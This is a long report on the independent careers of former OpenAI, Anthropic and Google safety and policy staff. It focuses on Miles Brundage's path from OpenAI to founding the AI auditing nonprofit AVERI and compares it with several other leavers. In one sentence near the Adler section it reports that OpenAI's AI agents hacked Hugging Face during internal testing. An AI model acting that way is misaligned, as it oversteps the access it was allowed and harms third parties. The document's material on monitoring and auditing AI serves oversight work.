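# Independent research careers of former frontier lab safety and policy staff

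## Who leaves, and what counts as independent research

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. They also employ people to study how the models could do harm and how companies and governments should handle them. Many of these people have left since 2024, some with a public warning. Some moved to a rival lab, started a company or took a job at a nonprofit. Others continued to research, write and advise under their own names. The fullest record of this kind of independent work comes from Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years.

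### The work inside a lab

Safety staff test models for dangerous behavior or try to make them reliable and controllable. Some of their work concerns systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI's stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an autonomous system that can do most economically valuable work, and "AGI safety" is research on how to keep such a system from causing a catastrophe. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that AGI safety researchers also developed some of the most effective methods for stopping current chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make a bioweapon.

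Policy staff research or advise on how companies and governments should govern AI. Brundage ran OpenAI's policy research and then became its senior advisor for AGI readiness, telling executives and the board how prepared he thought the company and the world were. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming program, in which outsiders probe a model for failures. They also drove its first several system cards, the reports that accompany a new model and describe its risks and tests, and published papers on AI regulation and on compute governance, the use of computing hardware as a policy tool. A policy team therefore started one of the company's main safety tests, so job titles are a poor guide to which kind of work a person did.

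### What a leaver gives up

People who leave a lab give up their salary. Labs also pay in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares or profits, which becomes the employee's own on a schedule called vesting. Anyone who leaves normally loses whatever has not yet vested. Vested shares are hard to live on while the company is private, because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Holders usually get cash through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they can sell some of their shares.

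Forlini (2026) reports in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that, according to two unnamed former OpenAI employees, many people, including some outside the leadership, made about $10 million in the company's recent buyout. Their impression is weak evidence of what a typical safety researcher received. If it is even roughly right, some people who left could afford many years without a salary, while colleagues still waiting for shares to vest had a strong reason to stay.

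Leaving a lab also reduces a researcher's access to models and hardware. Lab employees can run experiments on the company's own hardware and study models before their public release. Outsiders mostly work with released models through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model, and pay by use. Free or prepaid API credits lower the cost of this work, but they don't by themselves give access to unreleased models. Brundage expected to lose some information about the state of the art when he left. He did not think it would matter much, since in 2024 he saw no large gap between what the labs had and what anyone could use. That view is harder to defend now. In September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies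 are “gambling with our lives”*).

People who leave also lose their colleagues, which is the hardest loss to quantify. Brundage, who had managed dozens of people at OpenAI, wrote about how much he had learned from them.

These drawbacks probably affect safety staff more than policy staff. A paper on export controls requires documents and conversations, while an experiment on how a large model behaves under a new training method requires the model and the computing power to train it. Brundage thought there was more often a good case for working outside the labs on policy research than on safety and security, though he saw value in independent work on both.

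Despite the losses, leaving frees researchers from publication review, in which a company checks what its staff may publish. Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules and thought some limits reasonable in industry, but he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much." Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, was harsher. He told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had berated even a board member, Helen Toner, for coauthoring an AI safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

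### Four arrangements that go by one name

An independent researcher, in the sense used from here on, is someone who chooses their own questions and publishes without an employer's approval, whether the money comes from grants, savings, readers or fellowships. In ordinary use the word is looser. People apply it to at least four ways of working after a lab:

1. Working alone. The researcher has no institution, lives on savings, grants or the paying readers of a newsletter, and needs nobody's agreement on topic or timing.
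2. Holding a fellowship or a part-time affiliation. A university, think tank or foundation supplies a title and perhaps a stipend, and the researcher keeps their own agenda.
3. Founding a small organization. The founder still picks the questions, but now has to raise money, hire people and usually answer to a board.
4. Working for an existing nonprofit. The researcher has a salary and a manager again, and works within the organization's priorities.

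Few would dispute that solo researchers and fellows count as independent. Founders do at first, but perhaps less so as they add staff and funders. Nonprofit employees are independent of the labs, which is what matters for many purposes, but they still have an employer. The focus here is mainly on people who worked alone or on a fellowship, including those who later founded organizations.

People's plans do not always fit one category. When Brundage left, he meant to start a nonprofit, join one, or possibly both. He also invited existing organizations to host a "semi-autonomous" effort, which would have put him between a founder and an employee.

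A person can leave a lab's payroll and still depend on the lab for funding or other resources. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, API credits and early access to models for his new work, and assured him that it would not require review before publication. He put off a decision because accepting might reduce his independence or appear to do so. The worry seems sound, since a researcher who runs experiments on a company's free credits could lose them by annoying the company, even if nobody there asks to see a draft.

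### The departures, 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues, several of them safety researchers, left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 over its direction on safety and founded Anthropic. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. More safety staff left OpenAI in May 2024, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The two had led the superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and OpenAI dissolved the team.

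In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left within months, leaving about 16. Goldman names eight of those who left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the cofounder John Schulman. Kokotajlo did not think they had acted together. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. The estimate is his own, made four months after he left OpenAI, and it depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but did not give its own number. Some members of the old superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. The estimate gives little information about OpenAI's staffing after that summer.

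Some people who left OpenAI stayed in the industry. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own AI company.

Brundage's exit in October 2024 ended a second team, AGI Readiness. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the rest of the staff around the company. Some of the team's projects went to a mission alignment team that Joshua Achiam was then building. OpenAI disbanded that team too in early 2026, moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist," Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. By mid-August 2026 Achiam had also left. Staff on such teams could often take a different job at the same company instead of leaving, so it is hard to say how many would have stayed if their old jobs had continued.

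Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned and published a letter warning that "the world is in peril." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specific reason for leaving but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." Within days, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in a guest essay for The New York Times. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* covered the two resignations together.

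OpenAI lost several more people that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Achiam; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. By the time Heidecke left in July, Gizmodo was comparing safety leadership at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Not every exit in these months should be read as a protest. Commercial executives were leaving at the same time, and one of Axios's sources described the executive departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leadership.

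Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September 2026 drew wide attention, worked on pretraining rather than safety. Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years on this stage, in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced on September 7 or 8 (accounts differ) that he was quitting, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had decided to leave the industry altogether. Nolan writes that two senior safety researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what he said and kept their jobs. At least on that occasion, researchers at Anthropic could speak bluntly about the danger without resigning.

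David Robinson followed in early October, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. TechCrunch reported no link between the dismissals and Robinson's decision to leave.

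### The evidence and its weak point

Career histories show where former safety and policy staff went after leaving a frontier lab and how long they stayed. Financial records, where they exist, show who funded them. Exit terms determined what they could say, and access rules determined which models they could still use. Published work shows what they produced, and their own statements give their reasons, though people tend to describe their own choices favorably.

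All of this evidence is weakened by the fact that people who announce their departure are much easier to find than people who leave quietly. Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left with no public announcement, and her exit became known only because the Financial Times reported it. A junior researcher who left the same way would probably leave no public record beyond an updated professional profile. Google DeepMind's absence from the chronology above may mean that fewer of its safety staff left, or only that they left more quietly.

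Attention among the announced cases is just as uneven. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Leike was far more senior and made much the same complaint, but his post drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's reached roughly a million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), who reports these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mainly to timing. By September 2026, he argues, public opinion had turned against data centers and an audience was waiting. He adds that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it repeated, whether or not it is true, so the size of the audience doesn't show how well founded a warning was.

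The known cases are also biased toward people who were already prominent and for whom independent work succeeded at least for a while. Someone who plans to work independently has practical reasons to announce their departure publicly, since readers, funders and collaborators need to hear of them. Brundage's farewell post, for example, included a form for people who might want to work with him. Someone who tries solo research for six months, runs short of money and returns to a company job has no such reason to publicize it. The known cases can therefore show in some detail how an independent career runs, but nobody can calculate from them what share of leavers attempt one, or how many of those give up.

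## Miles Brundage, from OpenAI to his own institute

AI policy specialists knew Brundage's work before he left OpenAI, and he has publicly explained his decisions at almost every step. His essays and posts are dated, so readers can compare what he planned in October 2024 with what he did over the next two years. This makes his career good evidence of how a plan for independent work changes in practice. Readers can infer little from it about how a junior researcher would manage, because Brundage started with a doctorate, a long list of publications and many coauthors to call on.

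### Six years at OpenAI

Brundage came to AI from energy policy. He worked for two years at ARPA-E, a research agency within the US Department of Energy, before starting a PhD at Arizona State University on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. From 2016 to 2018 he was a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to his personal website, *Miles Brundage*, he was at OpenAI from 2018 through 2024. He joined as a research scientist on the policy team and rose to senior advisor.

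Brundage had admired OpenAI from the start. When it announced its existence in December 2015, he stayed up all night writing about what it might mean, and he later called his final post there "essentially my dream job." When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, he wrote that the news had concerned him because the company's nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He came to accept the change after looking at the safeguards in the new structure and learning how many colleagues had raised the same worry. After the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Brundage was among the first of more than 700 employees to sign a letter calling for Altman's return, according to the newsletter Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

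By October 2024, most of Brundage's early collaborators had left OpenAI. Obsolete checked four papers he coauthored in 2019 and 2020 and found that, of the 29 authors who worked at OpenAI at the time, only five were still there. Obsolete may have counted some people twice, and five years is a long time at a young company, so the figure is weak evidence of why they left.

He also said in his announcement that OpenAI was breaking up the AGI Readiness team. He did not say whether his resignation had led to the breakup or whether the company had already decided on it. If the company had already decided, staying at OpenAI would have meant taking a new job there.

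### Why he left

Brundage gave three reasons in his October 2024 essay and said it was hard to tell which was the most important.

Brundage left OpenAI partly because his job gave him no time to work on several topics he thought important. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he wanted to.

He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organization when you work closely with its people every day, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He wanted to argue that AI was improving very quickly and that governments needed to act sooner, but he had noticed that people often dismissed such claims as hype when they came from a company.

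Finally, Brundage had done much of what he set out to do. He had told OpenAI's executives and board where he saw gaps in the company's preparations. His work also covered the world's readiness, including the regulation of OpenAI itself, and he thought he could do more about that from outside the company.

OpenAI could in principle have solved the first problem by giving him more time and a lighter review. But it could not have solved the second, because even an employee who can write freely has a financial interest in the rules they recommend for the AI industry.

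Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either, but he did not denounce the company. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that being unready now was different from being off track. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work for many people. In his farewell message he urged colleagues to keep raising concerns, and told them that people nearly always overestimate the downsides of doing so. Altman was among those who commented on a draft of the essay, which may have softened it.

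Obsolete doubted that the essay gave the full explanation. The resignation came soon after reports that OpenAI planned to restructure as a for-profit company, as a condition of keeping $6.6 billion it had just raised. On the third reason, Obsolete quoted an outside commenter who argued that Brundage would surely have new things to say about AI policy, so if he had finished advising the executives, they had probably stopped listening. To explain his tone, Obsolete suggested that a safety employee who thinks a company can still change has a reason to leave quietly, because a public attack would discourage other careful people from joining.

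Brundage's emphasis on company culture fits that hypothesis, but so would almost any polite farewell. His public criticism of OpenAI in March 2025 is more informative. He accused the company of "rewriting history" about its cautious release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He had coauthored a paper on the model's policy implications, so he was disputing events he had witnessed. Since he was willing to criticize OpenAI by name less than five months after leaving, his mild tone in October probably didn't reflect a general reluctance to speak against the company, though he may have held back about his reasons for leaving.

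### Six research areas and what became of them

In the essay, Brundage laid out a loose plan. He had not decided whether to found a nonprofit or join one, or how much of his work would be research and how much advocacy. He had never founded a nonprofit, and he asked for help from people who knew how to manage one and raise money. He listed six research areas and said he might focus on one or two of them after exploring for a few months.

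He explored mostly in public. Brundage, in *Miles’s Substack*, his newsletter, published or linked to twelve pieces between mid-January and mid-June 2025. Buteau, in *Lessons from Miles Brundage*, a compilation of dated quotations, has nine more from the preceding three months. Together with his affiliations, the posts show roughly what happened to each area:

| Research area in October 2024 | What he did with it |
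|---|---|
| Assessing and forecasting AI progress | Left the main public-communication task to others in February 2025; commented on new models and advised a forecasting group |
| Regulating frontier AI safety and security | Made it his main subject, then narrowed it to auditing |
| Economic impacts of AI | Dropped it as a project in February 2025 |
| Speeding up beneficial uses of AI | Pursued it part-time through a think tank fellowship |
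| Compute governance | Touched on it in posts about other subjects |
| "AI grand strategy," or how humanity as a whole should handle the technology | Wrote occasional pieces, including one on a possible US–China deal and one on international inspections |

On February 15, 2025, Brundage published *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, which named five topics he was leaving to other people. He wrote that deciding what not to focus on had been the hardest part of sorting out his plans after OpenAI. He called all five topics extremely important but said his skills and knowledge suited other problems better.

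The topic of economic impacts came from the October list. Brundage expected AI to eliminate many millions of jobs within a few years and was especially worried about call center workers in developing countries. He would not work on this himself, but he wanted someone to forecast where the disruption would hit first and develop policies for it.

The other familiar item he left to others was helping people grasp how fast AI was improving. This was surprising, because in October he had named it as one of the subjects where he was most excited to be independent, since an outsider's warning would be harder to dismiss. He had once told other researchers that forecasting wasn't the best use of their time, but had since concluded that most policymakers would not act unless they felt some urgency. In February he had thought the public's failure to appreciate the situation might be the biggest bottleneck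 in AI policy.

Brundage could take on perhaps two large projects, and from the important topics he picked the ones he thought he would do best. He no longer had a team to which he could assign neglected topics, as he did at OpenAI, so he could only publish a list of them and hope that readers would take them up.

The remaining three topics were rules and technical infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), public understanding of how to use AI well, and a possible compromise between the United States and the European Union over the EU's AI Act. In October he had seen the Act as a promising opportunity, and he had since written two posts on it. He thought he might write another when the next draft of its code of practice for AI developers came out, but he had not published one in his newsletter by mid-June. A later CNAS biography, *Dr. Miles Brundage*,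 lists him as a member of the Act's scientific panel.

His new freedom shows most clearly in how quickly he could respond to events. When JD Vance, the US vice president, gave a surprising speech at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Brundage wrote his reaction at the airport and published it as an "emergency blog post." A company's reviewers would be unlikely to approve a senior adviser's comments on the vice president that quickly.

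### How auditing won

He had written about the subject he finally chose since his earliest posts. In the October essay, he asked how a company could prove that its models were safe without giving away valuable secrets. On the Monday after his last day at OpenAI, he published a post on how companies and militaries could show that their AI work was benign. He suggested as a model the inspections of chemical factories, which check for weapons production while protecting the factories' intellectual property.

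In January 2025 Brundage proposed an organization whose only job would be to verify what companies and countries claimed about their AI. Using it would be voluntary, and its findings would have force only if governments chose to act on them. In March he discussed private governance with Dean Ball, a policy writer who had made his own proposal for it. In May he argued that policymakers focused too much on individual AI systems and too little on the overall practices of the companies that built them. In June he set out a scheme of standards, incentives and evidence, and said he would prefer a US federal law that fined companies for breaking specific safety and security standards.

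According to Buteau, Brundage announced on July 16, in a post called *AI Auditing 2027*, that he was cofounding a nonprofit to make audits of frontier AI "effective and universal." He wrote that outside testing at the time was closer to "last-minute, black-box product testing," meaning that testers got a nearly finished model shortly before release and could not look inside it or the company.

Brundage had supported third-party audits in a large joint paper years earlier. During these months, he tested versions of the idea on readers and decided that it deserved most of his time. Later accounts can leave out that process. The summary of the April 2026 podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) refers to "why Brundage left OpenAI to build an independent nonprofit." When he left, founding a nonprofit was one of several possibilities, and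 his six areas did not include auditing by name.

### Titles without an employer

In April 2025, *Miles Brundage*, a biography on the publication site AI Frontiers, described Brundage as "an independent AI policy researcher." By then or soon afterwards, he also had an unusual number of part-time roles. He was a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation think tank. He belonged to the AI Governance Forum at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, and to a separate AI Policy and Governance Working Group. He also advised the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization, and Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts trends in AI. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists him as a strategy advisor.

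The IFP fellowship has produced the most visible result. IFP's page *Miles Brundage* describes his work there as research on how governments can speed up beneficial AI and make society more resilient to its advances. In August 2025 the institute published his report *Operation Patchlight*, on using advanced AI to give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity. The fellowship therefore let him keep working in an area from the October list that he barely covered in his newsletter, and gave him a publisher for work that needs more than a blog post.

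The other roles are harder to assess because advisers rarely leave a public record of their advice. His role at Epoch AI probably kept him close to work on measuring AI progress after he had stopped treating it as his own project. RAND and CNAS both work closely with US security officials, who may not read a newsletter. The titles would also have reassured an official or editor who had never heard of him, though Brundage needed that less than most people would. His biographies list the roles but don't indicate whether any are paid.

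As far as the biographies show, none of these roles gave Brundage a staff of his own. He could write commentary and an occasional report without one, but developing auditing standards, building software for auditors and persuading companies to try both requires engineers, lawyers and someone to run the operation. A fellow can't easily do all that alone, so Brundage's choice of subject probably did more to end his solo period than any discomfort with working by himself.

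He kept the affiliations after he founded his institute. *Miles Brundage (Miles)*, a 2026 biography from the research mentoring program MATS, still lists IFP, CNAS, Epoch AI and RAND alongside his new job.

### AVERI

The solo period lasted less than nine months if it ended with the July announcement, and was probably a little shorter, since he must have started work on the nonprofit before he announced it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched on January 15, 2026, just under fifteen months after his last day at OpenAI.

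In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes his institute as a US nonprofit think tank that is trying to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. In such an audit, as he defines it, an independent party verifies a developer's safety and security claims and compares the developer's systems and practices with a set of standards. Both tasks require secure access to information that the developer does not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that Brundage and 47 coauthors released with the launch, extends audits to how a company makes safety decisions, protects its information and uses its models internally.

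AVERI does not sell audits. "We're a think tank," Brundage told Fortune in an article that accompanied the launch, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* by Kahn (2026). He expected accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do the paid audits. There is a good argument for this separation, because an institute that earned money from audits would have a financial interest in the standards it was helping to write.

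AVERI's own work has three strands. The first is to write standards detailed enough for an auditor to apply. Its staff helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, which Brundage regards as an early "bronze standard" on the way to a gold one. The second is to make audits technically practical. His colleague Sean McGregor, for example, developed BenchRisk, a method for rating how far a benchmark can be trusted. An auditor could use it to vouch for the quality of a company's internal tests without publishing them. The third is to create demand for audits through laws and through insurers, investors and large customers who might insist on an audit before they commit money.

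Brundage named six colleagues at the launch: McGregor, Carly Tryens, George Balston, Grace Werner, A. Feder Cooper and Stone Addington. Some of these connections predated AVERI. Werner had written the article on a US–China deal with him in April 2025, and Cooper had commented on his farewell essay. Ball, his partner in the March dialogue, became one of five outside advisers. Working independently had evidently given Brundage a chance to try out future colleagues before he had jobs to offer.

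AVERI had seven people, half the number Brundage wanted. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff over two years. At least one senior person joined later. By fall 2026, MATS's *Patricia Paskov (Trish)* listed Paskov as AVERI's director of standards. Brundage wrote at the launch that the institute had already changed direction several times because so many organizations and companies in the field were starting and stopping projects.

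AVERI's most concrete work in 2026 was a test of a Google model that August. Outside testing normally forces one side to expose something valuable. If testers send their questions to the company's model, the company can see them and could train later models to do well on them. If the company instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it risks theft. The pilot put the encrypted questions and weights in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read, after each side had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) is Google DeepMind's account of the project, which also involved Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organizations.

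The test showed more about the method than about Google. AVERI gave the company a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest and fastest in its family, which had been generally available for more than a year. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. The pilot was consistent with the decision to stay out of the auditing business, since Brundage had said at the launch that AVERI would run a few pilots to take audits "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100." AVERI took no payment for this one, following a rule against accepting cash from frontier AI companies.

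AVERI also backed an Illinois bill that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. This makes part of AVERI's program compulsory for the largest companies, though its endorsement does not show that it changed the outcome. The audits will require workable standards and enough trained auditors by the 2028 start date.

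As AVERI's executive director, Brundage sets its strategy, leads its staff and builds partnerships, according to MATS. He answers to a board with two other members. He still writes his newsletter, but he now has to fit research around running an organization, and one reason he left OpenAI was a lack of time for research.

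## Other careers compared

Brundage worked on his own for less than nine months before he settled on auditing, which needed a staff. If he stopped working alone because of the subject, people who chose questions that one person can handle should have worked alone for longer. The other known careers fit that explanation fairly well, though there are few of them and several are connected.

The comparison covers nine people. Seven worked on safety or policy at OpenAI or Anthropic and left between May 2024 and February 2026, either to work independently or without naming a new employer. Page Hedley left OpenAI years earlier and later founded an organization with one of the seven. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 and comes from a different research community. The sample is drawn from news reports, biographies and the leavers' own writing, so it is not random and omits anyone who left quietly.

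| Person | Lab and role | Left | First year | Latest position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, co-lead of the Ethical AI team | December 2020 | Prepared a new institute | Founder of the DAIR institute (launched December 2021) |
| Page Hedley | OpenAI, policy and ethics adviser | Before December 2022 | No dated record | Cofounder of Guidelight AI Standards (May 2026) |
| Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI, policy researcher | May 2024 | No dated record | Independent researcher with a Harvard affiliation (December 2026) |
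| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior advisor for AGI readiness | October 2024 | Newsletter and part-time roles, then began a nonprofit | Executive director of AVERI (2026) |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety lead | November 2024 | Newsletter and mentoring | Cofounder of Guidelight AI Standards (May 2026) |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI, governance researcher | November 2024 | Independent research and fiction | Independent researcher (2026) |
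| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, policy researcher | Late 2024 | Planned a break, then a search for her next role | Managing director of Eleos AI Research (undated) |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of the Safeguards Research team | February 2026 | Planned to study poetry | None found after February 2026 |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | February 2026 | Junior fellow at Harvard | The same fellowship (February 2026) |

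### Steven Adler and Guidelight

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years but didn't announce it until late January (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). A count of departures based on news reports would have missed him for about two months. At OpenAI he had led tests of whether models had dangerous capabilities and could do useful AI research. His last project there was on personhood credentials, a way for people to prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy (MATS, *Steven Adler*).

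Adler published twelve posts in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, between April 4 and August 12, 2025, or about one every eleven days. He also became a mentor at MATS. Mentoring suits people who work alone because it provides junior collaborators whom they don't have to pay. That September he appeared on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, which listed his occupation as "independent AGI-readiness researcher" (Frazier and Adler, 2025).

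In May 2026, Adler founded Guidelight AI Standards with Hedley. By then he had worked independently for about eighteen months, at least twice as long as Brundage had.

Adler had been interested in standards for at least a year by then. In April 2025, he proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models. Two weeks later he argued that a "race to the top," in which labs compete to be the safest, would not be enough, and that the industry needed minimum safety practices. According to his MATS profile, he also wanted to explore more technical mechanisms that would let governments or groups of companies hold every lab to a high standard, such as a common protocol for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

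Adler's path therefore looks a lot like Brundage's. Each wrote publicly about several subjects and then founded an organization concerned with the rules for frontier labs, a subject that is probably too much for one person to work on alone.

Hedley, Adler's cofounder, had already spent years in the kind of organization Adler was now starting, and had experience with both applying for grants and funding them. The Org's *Page Hedley*, a directory entry, lists a research fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, where Hedley founded a forecasting platform called Foretell. Hedley ran or advised the Forecasting Research Institute from December 2022 to July 2023. The entry also lists a post as AI program director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, from April 2024 to April 2025.

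Hedley's career after OpenAI differs from Adler's. The directory lists a series of posts at nonprofits, some of them short, and no long period of solo work. Someone can work outside the labs for years this way without ever being independent in the strict sense.

Adler kept writing after he founded Guidelight. His profile from the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that trains writers, lists an essay on OpenAI's investigation of a rogue hacking incident (*Steven Adler*). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that summer that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. If the essay is about that incident, Adler wrote it at least two months after founding Guidelight.

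### Richard Ngo

Richard Ngo announced his resignation from OpenAI the same month Adler left. Brundage had been Ngo's boss until a few weeks earlier. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, Ngo planned to do "mostly-independent" research on AI governance and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

He has since worked on how groups of agents, meaning anything that pursues goals, form larger agents. MATS's *Richard Ngo* divides the problem into how smaller agents combine into a larger one that holds together, and how the larger one then changes what its members value. As a rough human comparison, a company can pursue a strategy that no single employee chose, and long-time employees may come to share its goals.

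Ngo's research is about as far from auditing as AI safety gets. It needs no confidential documents or cooperation from a lab, and at this stage most of it is probably conceptual work that one person can do. Ngo has worked alone for longer than Brundage did, as would be expected if the subject determines how long people stay independent.

Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Stephen Hsu, describes Ngo as an independent AI researcher and philosopher. Its notes mention his book of science fiction stories, published in December 2025. In the interview, Ngo remarks that Sam Altman has just got a new futurist, Joshua Achiam, who took that title in early 2026. Ngo had therefore been working independently for at least about fourteen months when they spoke, though the program notes still describe him as having "recently resigned."

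Ngo's job at OpenAI may also have prepared him unusually well for working alone. He told Hsu that he had been a futurist there, with a lot of intellectual freedom and little of the usual pressure to do particular kinds of research. Altman had wanted someone in the role and met with him regularly. Ngo had already been choosing many of his own questions while on a salary, so he had less to learn about working without instructions than a researcher who had always worked on a project team.

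### Rosie Campbell and Gretchen Krueger

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 and worked first on safety policies for its API, then on policy research, where she worked closely with Brundage. She left in late 2024, after Brundage left and the company dissolved the AGI Readiness team, because she saw no place there to continue that kind of work. She planned to take a break, then read, write and talk to people across the field before committing to a new role.

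Campbell, then, used her time on her own to look for a job. She meant to explore, among other questions, whether AI systems could be sentient and what people might owe them if they were. Biographies from MATS and the Foresight Institute, both titled *Rosie Campbell*, now list her as managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness and welfare. Neither gives a start date, so her search could have lasted two months or most of a year.

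Joining Eleos also returned Campbell to the kind of organization she had worked for before OpenAI. She had been assistant director of an AI safety center at UC Berkeley and had led work on safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit where Adler had been chief of staff. Krueger had worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and Brundage at an Oxford research institute. When the four left OpenAI, they already knew how nonprofits and universities worked, and they presumably knew people there who might hire or fund them.

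Cullen O'Keefe is a similar case, though there is no record of him working independently. He held policy and legal roles at OpenAI and became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, according to GovAI's *Cullen O’Keefe*. People with policy experience could evidently find nonprofit jobs.

Gretchen Krueger appears to have worked as an independent researcher the longest. *The Verge*'s *Another OpenAI departure signals safety concerns* reported that she announced her departure on May 22, 2024, a week after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and said she shared their concerns. More than thirty months later, the Berkman Klein Center's page *Gretchen Krueger* still describes her as an independent researcher and lists her as an affiliate of the center, which studies the internet and society at Harvard. She also volunteers at an organization called Evitable.

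Her current work is part research and part advocacy. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she has long challenged the assumption that powerful AI is inevitable, and now concentrates on helping people who resist the race to build and deploy it. A frontier lab would probably not pay for this work, and many AI policy institutes would struggle to accommodate it because they need the labs' cooperation. Her case suggests a second reason why some solo periods last, which is that a person's views may leave few employers to choose from.

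The thirty-month figure for her is uncertain because her biography describes her situation at the end of the period, and no dated record covers the middle. She could have held a job in 2025 and then left it.

### The departures of 2026

Nobody who left in 2026 has been gone for a full year. Sharma and Hitzig, who both resigned in February, come closest.

Sharma had led an Anthropic team that worked on AI misuse, misaligned systems and catastrophe prevention. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* describes his resignation letter, which had four footnotes and ended with a poem. He hoped to take a poetry degree and devote himself "to the practice of courageous speech," as Eastern Eye quotes him. No later position is known. He may not count as an independent researcher, since he announced no plan to continue AI research. The same is true of an unknown number of people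 who left with less publicity, so counting every departing safety researcher as a potential independent one would overestimate the size of the group.

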